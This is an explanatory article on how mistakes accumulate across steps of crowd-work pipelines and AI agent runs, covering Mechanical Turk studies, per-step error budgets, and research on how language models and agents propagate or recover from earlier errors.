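# How errors build up in multi-stage crowd workflows, and what it costs to keep each step reliable

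## Crowd workflows and why single answers cannot be trusted

Crowd work is paid work that someone splits into small pieces, called microtasks, and offers online to anyone willing to do them. A worker might say what is in a photograph, type out a few seconds of speech, or judge whether two listings describe the same product. Many microtasks take under a minute and pay a few cents. A crowd workflow links microtasks so that some workers start from what others have produced, which lets people who never meet write an article or edit an essay together. But any worker may make a mistake, and the next worker then builds on it.

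Most early experiments with such workflows ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that Amazon opened in late 2005. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people once signed up. She describes work that ranged from surveys to content moderation and AI training and was typically underpaid.

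A buyer on the site, whom Amazon called a requester, wrote the instructions for a task, set the price and posted it. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* from before the closure defined such a task as "a question that needs an answer". A worker picked a task from a list, accepted it and had to submit an answer before a timer ran out, or it was offered to other workers. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work, which released the payment, or reject it. Requesters could also pay a bonus for good work.

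Requesters could also ask for several answers to the same question, and Amazon made sure that each came from a different person. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, Amazon added a fee of 20% to the workers' reward, with a minimum of one cent, and another 20% if a requester wanted ten or more people on one task. A one-cent vote therefore cost two cents. At five cents each, nine answers cost 54 cents with the fee, and ten cost 70 cents.

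### From separate microtasks to workflows

At first, requesters mostly posted batches of unrelated tasks, such as labeling a thousand images. *TurKit*, a short 2009 paper by Little, Chilton and colleagues, proposed letting workers improve, vote on and sort each other's work under the control of an ordinary computer program. To demonstrate this, they offered workers five cents to make progress on deciphering a badly scrawled note, each starting from the latest version. An early version was mostly question marks, but the sixth was almost complete, with four mistakes.

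One of those four was already in the first version, which has "phoney" in parentheses where the note says "flowery". Parentheses were the agreed sign for an uncertain reading. By the sixth version, "phoney" appeared without them.

Little and colleagues' next, longer paper on *TurKit* opens with a toy program for a visitor to New York. Five workers take turns suggesting something fun to see, each shown the earlier ideas, and other workers then compare the ideas in pairs until the program has a ranked list. *CrowdForge* (Kittur, Smus and colleagues, 2011) applied crowd workflows to article writing, decision making and science journalism. For an encyclopedia-style article, some workers wrote an outline, others collected facts for each heading, others turned the facts into paragraphs, and a last step merged the paragraphs. Carnegie Mellon University, where the team worked, reported that the results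 compared favorably with articles by a single author, although the workers never spoke to each other.

A crowd market supplies many people for a few minutes each, so a requester with a large piece of work has to divide it. Writing is harder to divide than a pile of photographs. Kittur (2015) asks the reader to imagine a hundred workers told to improve whatever they find in a paper. They would duplicate each other's effort and make conflicting changes, and none of them would need to know the whole paper. A workflow is meant to impose order by determining who sees what, and when.

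Suppose a requester wants to turn forty paper receipts into an expenses claim. Reading the amount on one receipt is a *step*, a unit of work that yields one answer, and the forty readings together make up a *stage*. A second stage assigns each amount to travel, meals or equipment, and a final step adds everything up. The whole arrangement is the *workflow*. If three people read the same receipt and the requester keeps the amount that at least two of them give, that is *redundancy*. The reading still counts as one step, even though it took three microtasks. If another worker instead compares the receipt with the typed amount and says whether they match, that is *verification*. Without either, a 7 misread as a 1 carries through to the total, because the workers who sort and add the amounts have no reason to look at the receipt again.

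### How often a single answer was wrong

In *Soylent*, a 2010 paper about a Microsoft Word add-in that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening and proofreading, Bernstein, Little and colleagues gave an early estimate of how often crowd work is poor. After working with 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks, their rule of thumb was that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor.

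Their own measurements vary around that number. Of 126 suggestions for shortening a text, 37 (29%) were ungrammatical. In another test, students, office staff and one of the researchers described small jobs in their own words, and five workers did each job. On average, 70.8% of the results had no flaws. The error rate was higher in proofreading, where 28 of 62 suggested corrections (45%) were ungrammatical.

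These rates measure slightly different things. The 29% for shortening is probably too low, because a grammatical cut can still remove something the writer needed. The 45% may be too high, because the team counted each distinct correction once, so a right answer that four workers typed identically counts the same as one worker's mistake. All the rates come from a handful of texts, so the 30% is better treated as a rough estimate than as a constant of crowd work. Still, even if only one in five edits were bad, the edits would not be reliable enough to give to a writer.

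Bernstein and colleagues describe two kinds of problem worker. The "Lazy Turker" does only enough to get paid. Given an error-filled paragraph from a high-school essay on *Of Mice and Men*, one such worker corrected only one spelling mistake, by inserting a single letter. The 2015 reprint adds that this was the only word in the paragraph that a web browser would have underlined. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. Asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, one replaced the word "dominant" with ten adjectives in a row and left the sentence ungrammatical.

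Bernstein and colleagues think both types of worker are looking for a way to show that they have done the work. If so, the task is part of the problem. "Proofread this paragraph" has no clear end point, so one worker stops after the first visible change and another keeps making changes long after the useful ones are done.

Other workers tried in good faith but made the text worse. Proofreaders of the same material shortened the novel's title to *Of Mice*, replaced old grammatical errors with new ones, and in one case changed the text to say that *Of Mice and Men* is a film. This seems the most worrying kind of error for a workflow, because it adds false statements that the next person may take for the author's own, while a lazy proofreader leaves the text about as bad as it was. Some workers failed because they did not know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they could not tell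 that the writer meant the plural.

In the team's experience, lower pay slowed the work down without making it worse, and they point out that unpaid Wikipedia editors include plenty of Eager Beavers too. A single reader, paid or not, is a weak safeguard, and professionals also miss errors. The *Soylent* paper itself contains a grammatical error that its authors, six reviewers and Word's grammar checker all missed, and that the crowd later caught.

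### Closed questions and open-ended work

The 30% estimate applies to *open-ended* tasks, such as shortening a sentence, which have many acceptable answers. A *closed* question, such as what amount is on a receipt or which animal is in a photograph, has one right answer. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues make a related distinction between creation tasks, which ask for new content, and decision tasks, which ask for a judgment of existing content in a form that a computer can process, such as a number or a choice between two items. The two distinctions mostly coincide, but typing out a blurred passage is a creation task in their scheme even though each word has one correct reading.

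The difference matters because repeating a question has different effects in the two cases. If five people are asked for the amount on a receipt, the right answers will be identical, so a program can count the answers and keep the most common one. This works to the extent that people make their mistakes independently, which became harder to assume in the platform's last years. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original artificial artificial intelligence* mentions a 2023 study that found many crowd workers using language models. Workers who consult the same model may well share its mistakes.

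Five people asked to shorten a sentence will probably write five different versions. The requester can't choose among them by counting matching answers, because good answers can differ. Paying for more answers gives the requester a wider choice, but someone still has to recognize the best one. When Little and colleagues had workers invent names for six imaginary companies, those who saw earlier suggestions produced slightly better names on average, but people working alone came up with the top-rated name for four of the six.

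Open-ended work is also harder to check. With closed questions, a requester can include a few with known answers and see who gets them wrong. Bernstein and colleagues note that this helps less with open-ended work, because one stored answer cannot represent all the good ones. The usual solution is to turn the open question into a closed one. Another worker judges whether the shortened sentence is grammatical, or picks the better of two versions, and a program counts the votes. *Soylent*'s method, Find-Fix-Verify, ends with such a vote, but the voters are also crowd workers and can be wrong.

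Closed questions can also be hard to answer reliably. In *Quality assessment in crowdsourced classification tasks*, Bu, Simperl and colleagues (2019) studied three image-sorting jobs from citizen science, each a series of multiple-choice questions. In Galaxy Zoo, for example, a worker who calls a galaxy smooth must next say how round it is. The researchers combined paid workers' answers by several methods and counted an image as correct only if every answer in the series was right. The highest accuracy was 46% for wildlife photographs, 53% for night photographs from the International Space Station and 58% for galaxies.

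So even when several people answered each closed question, about half the images still ended up with at least one wrong answer. The length of the series does not explain the ranking, since the galaxies needed up to nine answers and the wildlife only two. The wildlife questions may have gone worse because each offered more than ten options. For the two shorter series, accuracy was around 30% higher with volunteers than with paid workers.

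Even when a task has a right answer, workers who see each other's guesses can build on a mistake. Little and colleagues had sixteen workers in succession decipher each of twelve blurred passages, and had others attempt the same passages alone. On average, the two arrangements did about equally well. But early workers misread one passage, which began "Please do not touch anything", as an invitation to ask for anything one needs, and later workers kept that reading because it made some sense. After sixteen rounds, 30% of the words were right, while several people working alone deciphered the whole passage almost perfectly.

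Every remedy so far means paying more people. In the same set of experiments, Little and colleagues paid workers to write short descriptions of photographs. Six attempts at describing one picture cost 12 cents, at two cents each. Workers then chose among them through five comparisons, each with five one-cent votes, which cost another 25 cents. About two thirds of the wages for a single caption went to deciding which one to keep, and the workflow ended there. In a longer workflow, other workers would have built on that caption, and their answers would have needed votes too.

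What does a trustworthy final answer cost when each answer may be wrong and later work depends on it? This question matters to AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, because of a proposal for supervising AI called amplification. Amplification would answer hard questions by delegating the parts to many copies of a weaker answerer, so it depends on very many small answers being right.

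## Setting a reliability target for each step

Suppose 19 workers each read the amount on one receipt in an expenses claim, and another worker adds up the amounts. If each of these 20 steps is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nearly two claims in three will contain a mistake, which will usually make the total wrong, even though each worker would look good on a spot check.

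In general, take n steps that must all be right. Each has a *per-step error rate* e, the probability that its answer is wrong when its input is right. The *end-to-end reliability*, the probability that the final answer is right, is then

(1 − e)^n

A requester usually needs to work backwards from the total error d that they can tolerate to the error that each step may have, called the step's *error allowance*. For small d, the allowance is very close to d/n, where n is the number of steps. A requester who accepts a wrong final result 5% of the time can allow each of the 20 steps an error of about 0.25%, or one mistake in 400. The exact formula gives 0.256%, so each step must be right about 99.74% of the time. Such a step makes about a twentieth as many mistakes as one that is right 95% of the time.

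With 1,000 steps, the allowed error rate per step falls to 0.005%, or one mistake in 20,000. Workers accurate enough for the small claim would almost always get the 1,000-step claim wrong.

| Each step is right | All 20 steps are right | All 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | practically never |
| 99% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 99.74% | 95% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 37% |
| 99.995% | 99.9% | 95% |

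Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the rule to calculate how many steps a given accuracy allows. If s is the required end-to-end reliability, the maximum number of steps is ln(s)/ln(1 − e). At 99% accuracy per step, a workflow can have about 69 steps before it fails more often than it succeeds, but only five if it must succeed 95% of the time. Increasing per-step accuracy to 99.9% raises that limit from five to 51, so a small gain allows many more steps when accuracy is already high.

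*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which language models solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes just over a million moves, all of which must be right. With a 1% error rate, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average. A 95% chance of a perfect run requires an error rate of roughly one in 20 million moves. The team aimed for that rate by having models vote on every move.

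### How the shape of the workflow changes the sum

Under the product rule, the accuracy each step needs depends on how many steps must be right, not on their order. If nineteen people read receipts in parallel and one person adds them up, each must be as accurate as the people in a twenty-person chain, where each step builds on the last, to reach the same overall reliability.

A tree of questions can contain far more steps than levels. If a question splits into ten smaller ones, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again, the tree has four levels and 1,111 steps. If every parent needs all ten of its sub-answers to be right, its reliability is its own accuracy times the tenth power of its children's reliability. When each step is 99.74% accurate, answers are right 97% of the time one level above the bottom, 75% of the time two levels above it, and 6% of the time at the top.

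In a decision tree, by contrast, each case follows a single branch. A galaxy in Bu and colleagues' study needed between one and nine answers. At 95% accuracy per question, the shortest path would be right 95% of the time and the longest 63%.

Some final steps can tolerate a few wrong inputs. Suppose nineteen workers each judge whether one customer review is favorable, and a twentieth reports what most customers thought. If the true count is 12 to 7, misjudging any two reviews doesn't change the majority. If each step is 95% reliable, the final report is right at least 89% of the time, compared with 36% if every step had to be correct. Its reliability can't rise much above 95%, even if the count could tolerate more misjudged reviews, because the twentieth worker can still report the result wrongly.

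A similar advantage appears in groups of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that corrupted messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks, while those in sequential and hierarchical arrangements completed about 3%. In the flat arrangement, the right information could still reach an agent by another path.

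A later step can also repair an error. The worker adding up the receipts might notice a $700 sandwich and look at that receipt again. If each step makes a right answer wrong with probability e and corrects a wrong one with probability r, the chance of a right answer settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling toward zero. With e at 5% and r at 25%, it is 83% after 20 steps and still 83% after 1,000. With e still at 5%, reaching 95% would require an r of 95%. A worker would then do as well from a wrong input as from a right one, so the earlier steps would hardly matter.

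Some errors become impossible to repair. Wang and colleagues add a permanent failure state to this kind of model. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error into a clean run, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If the chance of recovery rises from zero to 25% per step, the share of runs that are clean after 100 steps rises from about 5% to about 60%. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the result does not predict the size of the gain in a real workflow.

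When answers are numbers, a step can also repair part of an error. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, model reasoning as a series of steps that each multiply the inherited error by some factor and add a new random error. The inherited error shrinks if the step is well aimed and grows if it is misdirected. Because every step adds new error, their model has a best number of steps, beyond which more reasoning makes the answer worse on average.

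### Missed items

The calculations so far assume that someone has found all the receipts. Suppose a worker must first pick them out of a box of papers. The worker might include a shopping list by mistake or overlook a receipt. A later worker who checks each selected paper can throw the shopping list away but will never see the overlooked receipt.

If the search misses each receipt 5% of the time, it finds all nineteen only 38% of the time, and even perfect work in later steps cannot raise that figure. If the check then wrongly discards 2% of the real receipts it is given, only 93% of all the real receipts remain after both stages.

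A requester therefore needs separate allowances for false items and missed ones. It usually makes sense to let the search include too much, provided the later check can handle the extra items, and to be strict about misses. If the requester allots three of the five percentage points of tolerated error to misses, the search can overlook about one receipt in 630. Comparing the list with a bank statement could recover a missed receipt, but that is a second search and needs its own source of information.

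A wrong answer to an early question can lose information in the same way. For the night photographs in Bu and colleagues' study, the first question has seven options, and only "city" leads to further questions about cloud and sharpness. If a dim city is classified as a black image, nobody answers those two questions about it.

### When the steps are not independent

The d/n allowance is safer than the formula it comes from because it holds however the errors are related. A workflow can go wrong only if at least one step fails on a correct input, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the per-step error rates. For example, twenty steps that each fail on 0.25% of correct inputs will spoil at most 5% of the claims.

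Independence matters more for predicting how a workflow will perform when it misses the target. It also matters whether an error rate measured on a separate test still holds inside the workflow.

Differences between steps change the prediction only a little, unless they are extreme. If ten steps are perfect and ten are right 90% of the time, the average is 95% and the whole workflow succeeds 35% of the time instead of 36%. The allowances don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to d. A hard step can have 3%, which leaves about 0.1% for each of the other nineteen.

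Differences between cases matter more. Suppose half the claims have crisp receipts, which workers process correctly 99% of the time at each step, and half have faded ones, which they process correctly 91% of the time. The average is again 95%, but 48% of the claims now succeed, including 82% of those with crisp receipts and 15% of those with faded ones. The product rule underestimated the overall success rate and greatly overestimated the rate for faded receipts.

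AI agents show this clustering clearly because researchers can run the same agent on the same task repeatedly. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested 12 models on 396 tasks and found an average success rate of 49.2%. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 12% of the tasks would have succeeded on all three attempts. In fact, 32.9% did. Some of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together, but when the same model repeated a task with the same software, the outcome changed only about 22% of the time. With even odds of success on each attempt, it would have changed half the time.

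METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found a similar pattern. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

Errors can also cause more errors, as when workers kept building on a misread line in the blurred-text experiment. To study this in language models, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them add one word's number to a running total at every turn. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, yet even the best had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the worse a model did at the next addition, even though only that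 addition was scored. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

A step can become harder even when there were no earlier mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small language model chains of simple arithmetic. When a task had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got them all right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, only 573 of 800 did. The implied error rate per step rose from about 0.6% to 1.4%. In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the difference. A requester who tests workers on one clean receipt and then shows them a page of forty could underestimate their error rate for the same reason.

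Errors that cancel make the final result more reliable than the product rule predicts. If workers read one receipt $10 too high and another $10 too low, the total is still right. For a yes-or-no answer passed along a chain of n workers, each of whom reverses it with probability e, the final answer is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2. With a 5% error rate and 20 steps, that is 56%, compared with 36% under the product rule, but only slightly better than the 50% from a coin toss.

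### The constant-failure-rate model of AI agents

METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks and how often AI agents complete the same ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Success then falls exponentially with task length. If h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it completes a task of t minutes with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of an hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.

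This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis that adds a second number, k, for how the failure rate changes over time. A k of 1 means the rate is constant, and a k below 1 means it falls over time. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This would make agents better than the constant-rate model predicts on very long tasks but worse on short ones. With a k of 0.6, the task length for 99% success is less than a thousandth of the half-life, compared with about a seventieth under a constant rate.

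But a falling average failure rate may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the hard ones mostly fail early and the easy ones remain, so the average rate appears to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao later proved that curves of the kind METR fits, unless they are very steep, are compatible with a falling, constant or rising rate within each task.

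Repeated runs can help distinguish between these explanations because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in METR's repeated runs, and the estimates for several of the strongest models suggested a rising one. Those estimates assume that the start of a long task is as hard as the same work on its own, which was false in the arithmetic experiment.

Other 2026 data are mixed. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, examined 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming puzzles and found moderate support for exponential decay. When they grouped the puzzles by human solving time, the curves fitted well (median R² of 0.92), but grouping also smooths out differences between individual puzzles. They also cite an earlier study of problems that combine several mathematical skills, in which solve rates were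 close to the product of the rates for each skill.

The evidence against a constant failure rate per minute seems stronger. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. Evidence on long tasks is limited. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured with people.

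These agents' tasks also differ from those in crowd workflows because METR chooses tasks that nobody could trivially split. For example, it does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. A requester who has already split the work can measure each step's failure rate directly instead of inferring it from the success of the whole.

Measuring a very low error rate takes a lot of data, though. METR reports no task length for 99% success, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A requester would also need a large sample. To be 95% confident that a step meets the one-in-400 allowance, they would need to check about 1,200 answers against the truth and find no mistakes. For each step of the 1,000-step workflow, they would need to check about 60,000.

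## Finding where errors enter and how they travel

When the total on an expenses claim is wrong, the requester knows that some step failed but can't tell which one from the total alone. The worker who added up the amounts may have made a mistake, or may have correctly added amounts that someone else misread.

The most direct way to find where errors enter is to run each step twice, once on correct input that the requester has prepared and once on whatever earlier workers produced. The first run measures the step's own error rate, and any additional errors in the second come from the input. Suppose workers sorting purchases into travel, meals and equipment get 96% right from accurate descriptions but only 80% right from descriptions that other workers typed. Better sorters would raise accuracy by a few points at most, unless they were also good at spotting bad typing, so the typing deserves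 attention first. If the figures were 81% and 80%, the problem would be the sorting.

This requires knowing the right output of every step. Finding those outputs is too expensive for a whole job, but a requester can afford it for a small sample before paying for the rest.

### A mystery in five steps

*Dropping the Baton?* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using a mystery adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Workers were told that four named terrorists would set off a bomb made of the plastic explosive C-4 at 9 a.m. on April 30, 2003. They had to work out the target, which was the New York Stock Exchange, from 15 fictional intelligence reports, most of them around 400 words long. Ten reports mixed useful facts with noise, and five were decoys that described similar plots. Crowd workers had already failed to solve this mystery with a similar pipeline,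 so the team expected to find errors.

They hired 325 workers on Mechanical Turk for five steps:

1. Three workers rate the relevance of each report, and the majority decides whether to keep it.
2. One worker extracts the important facts as short sentences, and another corrects the list.
3. Three workers tag each fact with any possible target it mentions and with the known details of the plot it relates to. The software then gathers the facts about each place into a profile.
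4. Three workers judge which place is the most likely target.
5. One worker writes up the case for the winning place, and another revises it.

In the main comparison, each microtask contained a single report, fact or profile. The team ran steps 2 to 5 twice, once on correct input derived from the exercise's answer sheet and once on earlier workers' output. Step 1 always used the raw reports, so one run served both versions. In two more runs, which used only earlier workers' output, workers received three items at a time or all items at once.

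None of the three runs on workers' output found the stock exchange:

| Items per microtask | Useful reports kept (of 10) | Misleading reports kept (of 5) | Facts extracted | Place chosen | Key facts in the final story (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 2 | 16 | An apartment in Queens | 1 |
| Three | 9 | 1 or 3 (the paper gives both) | 12 | New York State | 0 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 7 | Springfield, Virginia | 1 |

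### How the answer got lost

The workers who saw one report at a time dropped three useful reports, including the only one about the stock exchange. Two of the three referred to terrorists by aliases that a different report explained, so a worker looking at either one alone had little reason to think it mattered. The third named a terrorist whose name was in the raters' instructions, but most of its raters rejected it.

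After that, the workers in Step 4 could not choose the correct answer, because the exchange was not among the eight places they had to judge. They chose an apartment in Queens that the reports listed as the address of two of the terrorists under their aliases. "The USA" came second with almost the same score.

Giving workers more context solved this part of the problem. Those who saw three reports together, or all fifteen, kept the stock exchange report. The run with all fifteen is weaker evidence, though, because it kept 14 of them and two of its three workers typed filler instead of explaining their ratings. The run with three reports per microtask was more selective.

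But in both of these runs, the workers who extracted facts in step 2 lost the answer again. They wrote down nothing about the stock exchange, even though the report was in front of them. With three reports per microtask they ignored three useful reports completely, and with all the reports at once they ignored five. Workers who read one report at a time never skipped a useful one entirely. The extra context that helped people judge whether a report mattered seems to have made extracting facts from it too big a job.

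A requester who checked only whether the key report made it through step 1 would have wrongly thought the problem was solved. It helps to track a few important items through the final step.

### Inherited, compounding and cured errors

Li and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen after an early mistake. An *inherited error*, such as the missing stock exchange, is one that a later step passes on. In another example, a worker in step 2 wrote that Cedric Whappadder, one of the terrorists, would pick up a carpet, and the mistake reached the final story. Whappadder actually owned the carpet shop, and a customer was coming to collect the "carpet", which was the explosive.

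A *compounding error* is a new mistake that bad input helps to cause. Many facts from step 2 were incomplete or full of typos, and some were in all capitals. Workers who tagged these facts typed more meaningless explanations than workers with correct input. They also created three place profiles from misleading reports. In the last step, writers connected irrelevant events to relevant ones because the dates were close.

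The boundary between these categories is blurry. Li and colleagues called it compounding when a worker extracted facts from a misleading report kept in step 1, even though the worker had only followed the task instructions.

An *accidental cure* happens when workers in a later step remove an error they weren't asked to look for. In step 3, workers dropped three irrelevant facts because they saw no connection to the plot. In step 4, workers ruled out places that hardly seemed worth attacking. They also made up for some of the missing evidence by guessing from the explosives in a New Jersey carpet shop that the target was nearby, which helps explain how they got the right city but the wrong address.

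When later steps corrected earlier errors, they mostly did so by removing material that didn't belong. Each step condensed the material, which gave useless facts several chances to drop out, but useful facts could be lost in the same way.

The instructions told workers that their input came from earlier workers, but most of them still treated it as correct. They did not spend significantly more or less time on it than others spent on correct input. Expert analysts usually go back to the raw material before they reuse someone's analysis, but workers in the later steps couldn't do this because they received only facts or profiles.

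### How much a single run can show

The clearest difference appeared in step 5. Writers who received the correct profile of the stock exchange included all six key facts in their story, while those who received the crowd's winning profile included only one. The gap remained when four more pairs of workers repeated each version, so an unlucky choice of writer doesn't explain it. All the stories from correct input were complete. Three of the four from crowd input repeated the mistake about the carpet, and the fourth contained only "all terrorist attack attempt in April month".

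But the six-against-one result measures only the last step, because its writers started from a finished and correct profile. The whole workflow might not have recovered all six facts even if step 1 had kept the right reports.

More surprisingly, workers in Step 2 found more of the facts on the answer sheet using the crowd's selection of reports than using the correct one, even though the crowd's selection lacked three useful reports. The worse selection is very unlikely to have helped them. Both selections included the same seven useful reports, with the same instructions, so any difference in the facts found in those seven had to come from which workers handled them. Each report had only one writer and one reviewer, and the step recovered only about half of the facts overall.

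Li and colleagues suspected that some workers had done only the minimum the task required. They repeated the step with 38 new workers and asked for at least two facts per report. Most wrote exactly two, and the quality did not improve. This suggests a problem with the step itself, which had worked in an earlier study with reports of 50 to 100 words. A requester who saw only the poor final story might have blamed step 1 alone.

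The same kind of luck could explain other differences in the study, which used one mystery and, apart from the repeats of steps 2 and 5, one run per condition. Three workers' ratings decided whether a report survived, so keeping nine reports instead of seven is weak evidence that three reports per microtask is a better size than one. The team tested correct input only with single-item microtasks, and they accepted any worker with an approval rate above 90%, a lower bar than most similar studies set. The study is good evidence that each kind of propagation occurs in crowd work, but it can't show how common each one is.

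### Building on earlier work or starting fresh

Little and colleagues made a similar comparison within a single step in their blurred-text experiment. *Iterative* work, in which people built on earlier guesses, got 65% of the words right, while *parallel* work, in which people saw no earlier guesses, got 62%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The average doesn't show the harm to individual passages. In the passage that workers misread as an invitation, most words had guesses by the eighth round, and eight more workers changed almost nothing. People who saw earlier guesses also spent less time, an average of 130 seconds compared with 159 for those who didn't. One worker on another passage complained that the filled-in words made it hard to see anything else.

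A coherent wrong answer may cause later workers more trouble than an obvious gap. Correcting one word of a coherent misreading makes the sentence look worse, so a worker has to replace the whole reading at once.

Earlier answers can narrow people's thinking even when they contain no mistakes. When workers invented names for an online chat company, the first worker used "chat" in all five suggestions, and the next two did the same. Only three of the first fifteen names from people working alone contained the word.

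Building on earlier work did help with image descriptions, which scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for people who started from scratch. The iterative descriptions were longer, which was enough to explain the difference. Each round also included a vote between the new description and the best one so far, so workers could reject a bad change. In the blurred-text task, each worker received the latest guesses without a vote.

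Little and colleagues suggest starting several separate chains and continuing only the best one, or hiding some guesses at random so that people have to look at the words again. They didn't test either idea. Separate chains would at least make a bad start visible, because the other chains would probably produce different guesses.

### Language models and their own mistakes

During a long task, a language model's input includes its own earlier answers, much as a worker in a chain sees other people's. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, planting mistakes in the earlier totals made models worse at the next addition. Bigger models were no more resistant to these mistakes. When all the earlier totals were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at the hundredth turn, so the length of the task wasn't the cause of their errors.

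The exceptions were models that reasoned before answering, perhaps because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals. Showing the other models only the most recent turns also helped. Telling models to recheck their earlier work had mixed results, because some made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

That was in 2025, and no one seems to have published results from the same test on the strongest models of late 2026. Research on other 2026 models makes it doubtful that reasoning has solved the problem outside simple addition.

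In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs by AI agents, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. They also had a language model classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

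These numbers probably overstate how much one mistake causes the next. If a task is too hard for an agent, wrong steps will cluster even if none causes another. The same caution applies to *The Cost of Failure* (2026), in which GPT-5 succeeded on one set of tasks in 90.9% of runs without an execution error and 61.5% of runs with one. *DeLoop* (2026) counted runs in which an agent repeated an earlier action and got the same result. On average, 59.5% of these runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others, but the repetition could be a symptom of a hard task as well as a cause of failure.

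Reasoning models look less resistant to earlier mistakes in longer writing than in addition. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) split long answers into small parts and found that a part was less likely to be right when more of the earlier parts were wrong. This result, again a correlation, held for reasoning models too, though models handled earlier mistakes better in code. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that mistakes in a model's earlier turns could mislead it even on problems it was initially confident about. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem without such mistakes correlated only weakly with accuracy with them (0.13). The correlation was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52).

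Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the year's most informative experiment, reported in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They restored each situation exactly, edited the agent's history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then counted how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

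With the original history, the result was 50%. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised it to 66%, while an equally long note with no information gave 51%. When the researchers rewrote the history to suggest that the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the result fell to 44%.

This result is compatible with the running-total experiment, in which models did better without their mistakes in view. Sinha and colleagues scored only the next addition in that experiment, and old mistakes didn't help with that. In the grid, the wrong value was still there and someone had to change it, so the record of the mistake was useful evidence. A requester who tidies up a worker's notes but leaves the wrong answer in the spreadsheet likewise removes evidence that could help someone correct it.

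Most of the benefit from the note came at the entry it named, and a note that gave only the correct value produced most of the same gain. Flagging the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore show that these models can use a correction from someone who knows the answer, which is easier than finding the mistake themselves.

An agent's recovery from a mistake also depended on its environment. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed problems they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. The researchers think noticing a mistake was not enough without feedback to confirm the fix.

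### Signs of each kind of error

The step where a problem becomes visible is often a poor place to start looking for its cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents and trace each failure to its origin. Half of the errors entered within the first 18% of the run, and the symptom typically appeared another 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it leaves out any runs that an agent saved by acting on such evidence.

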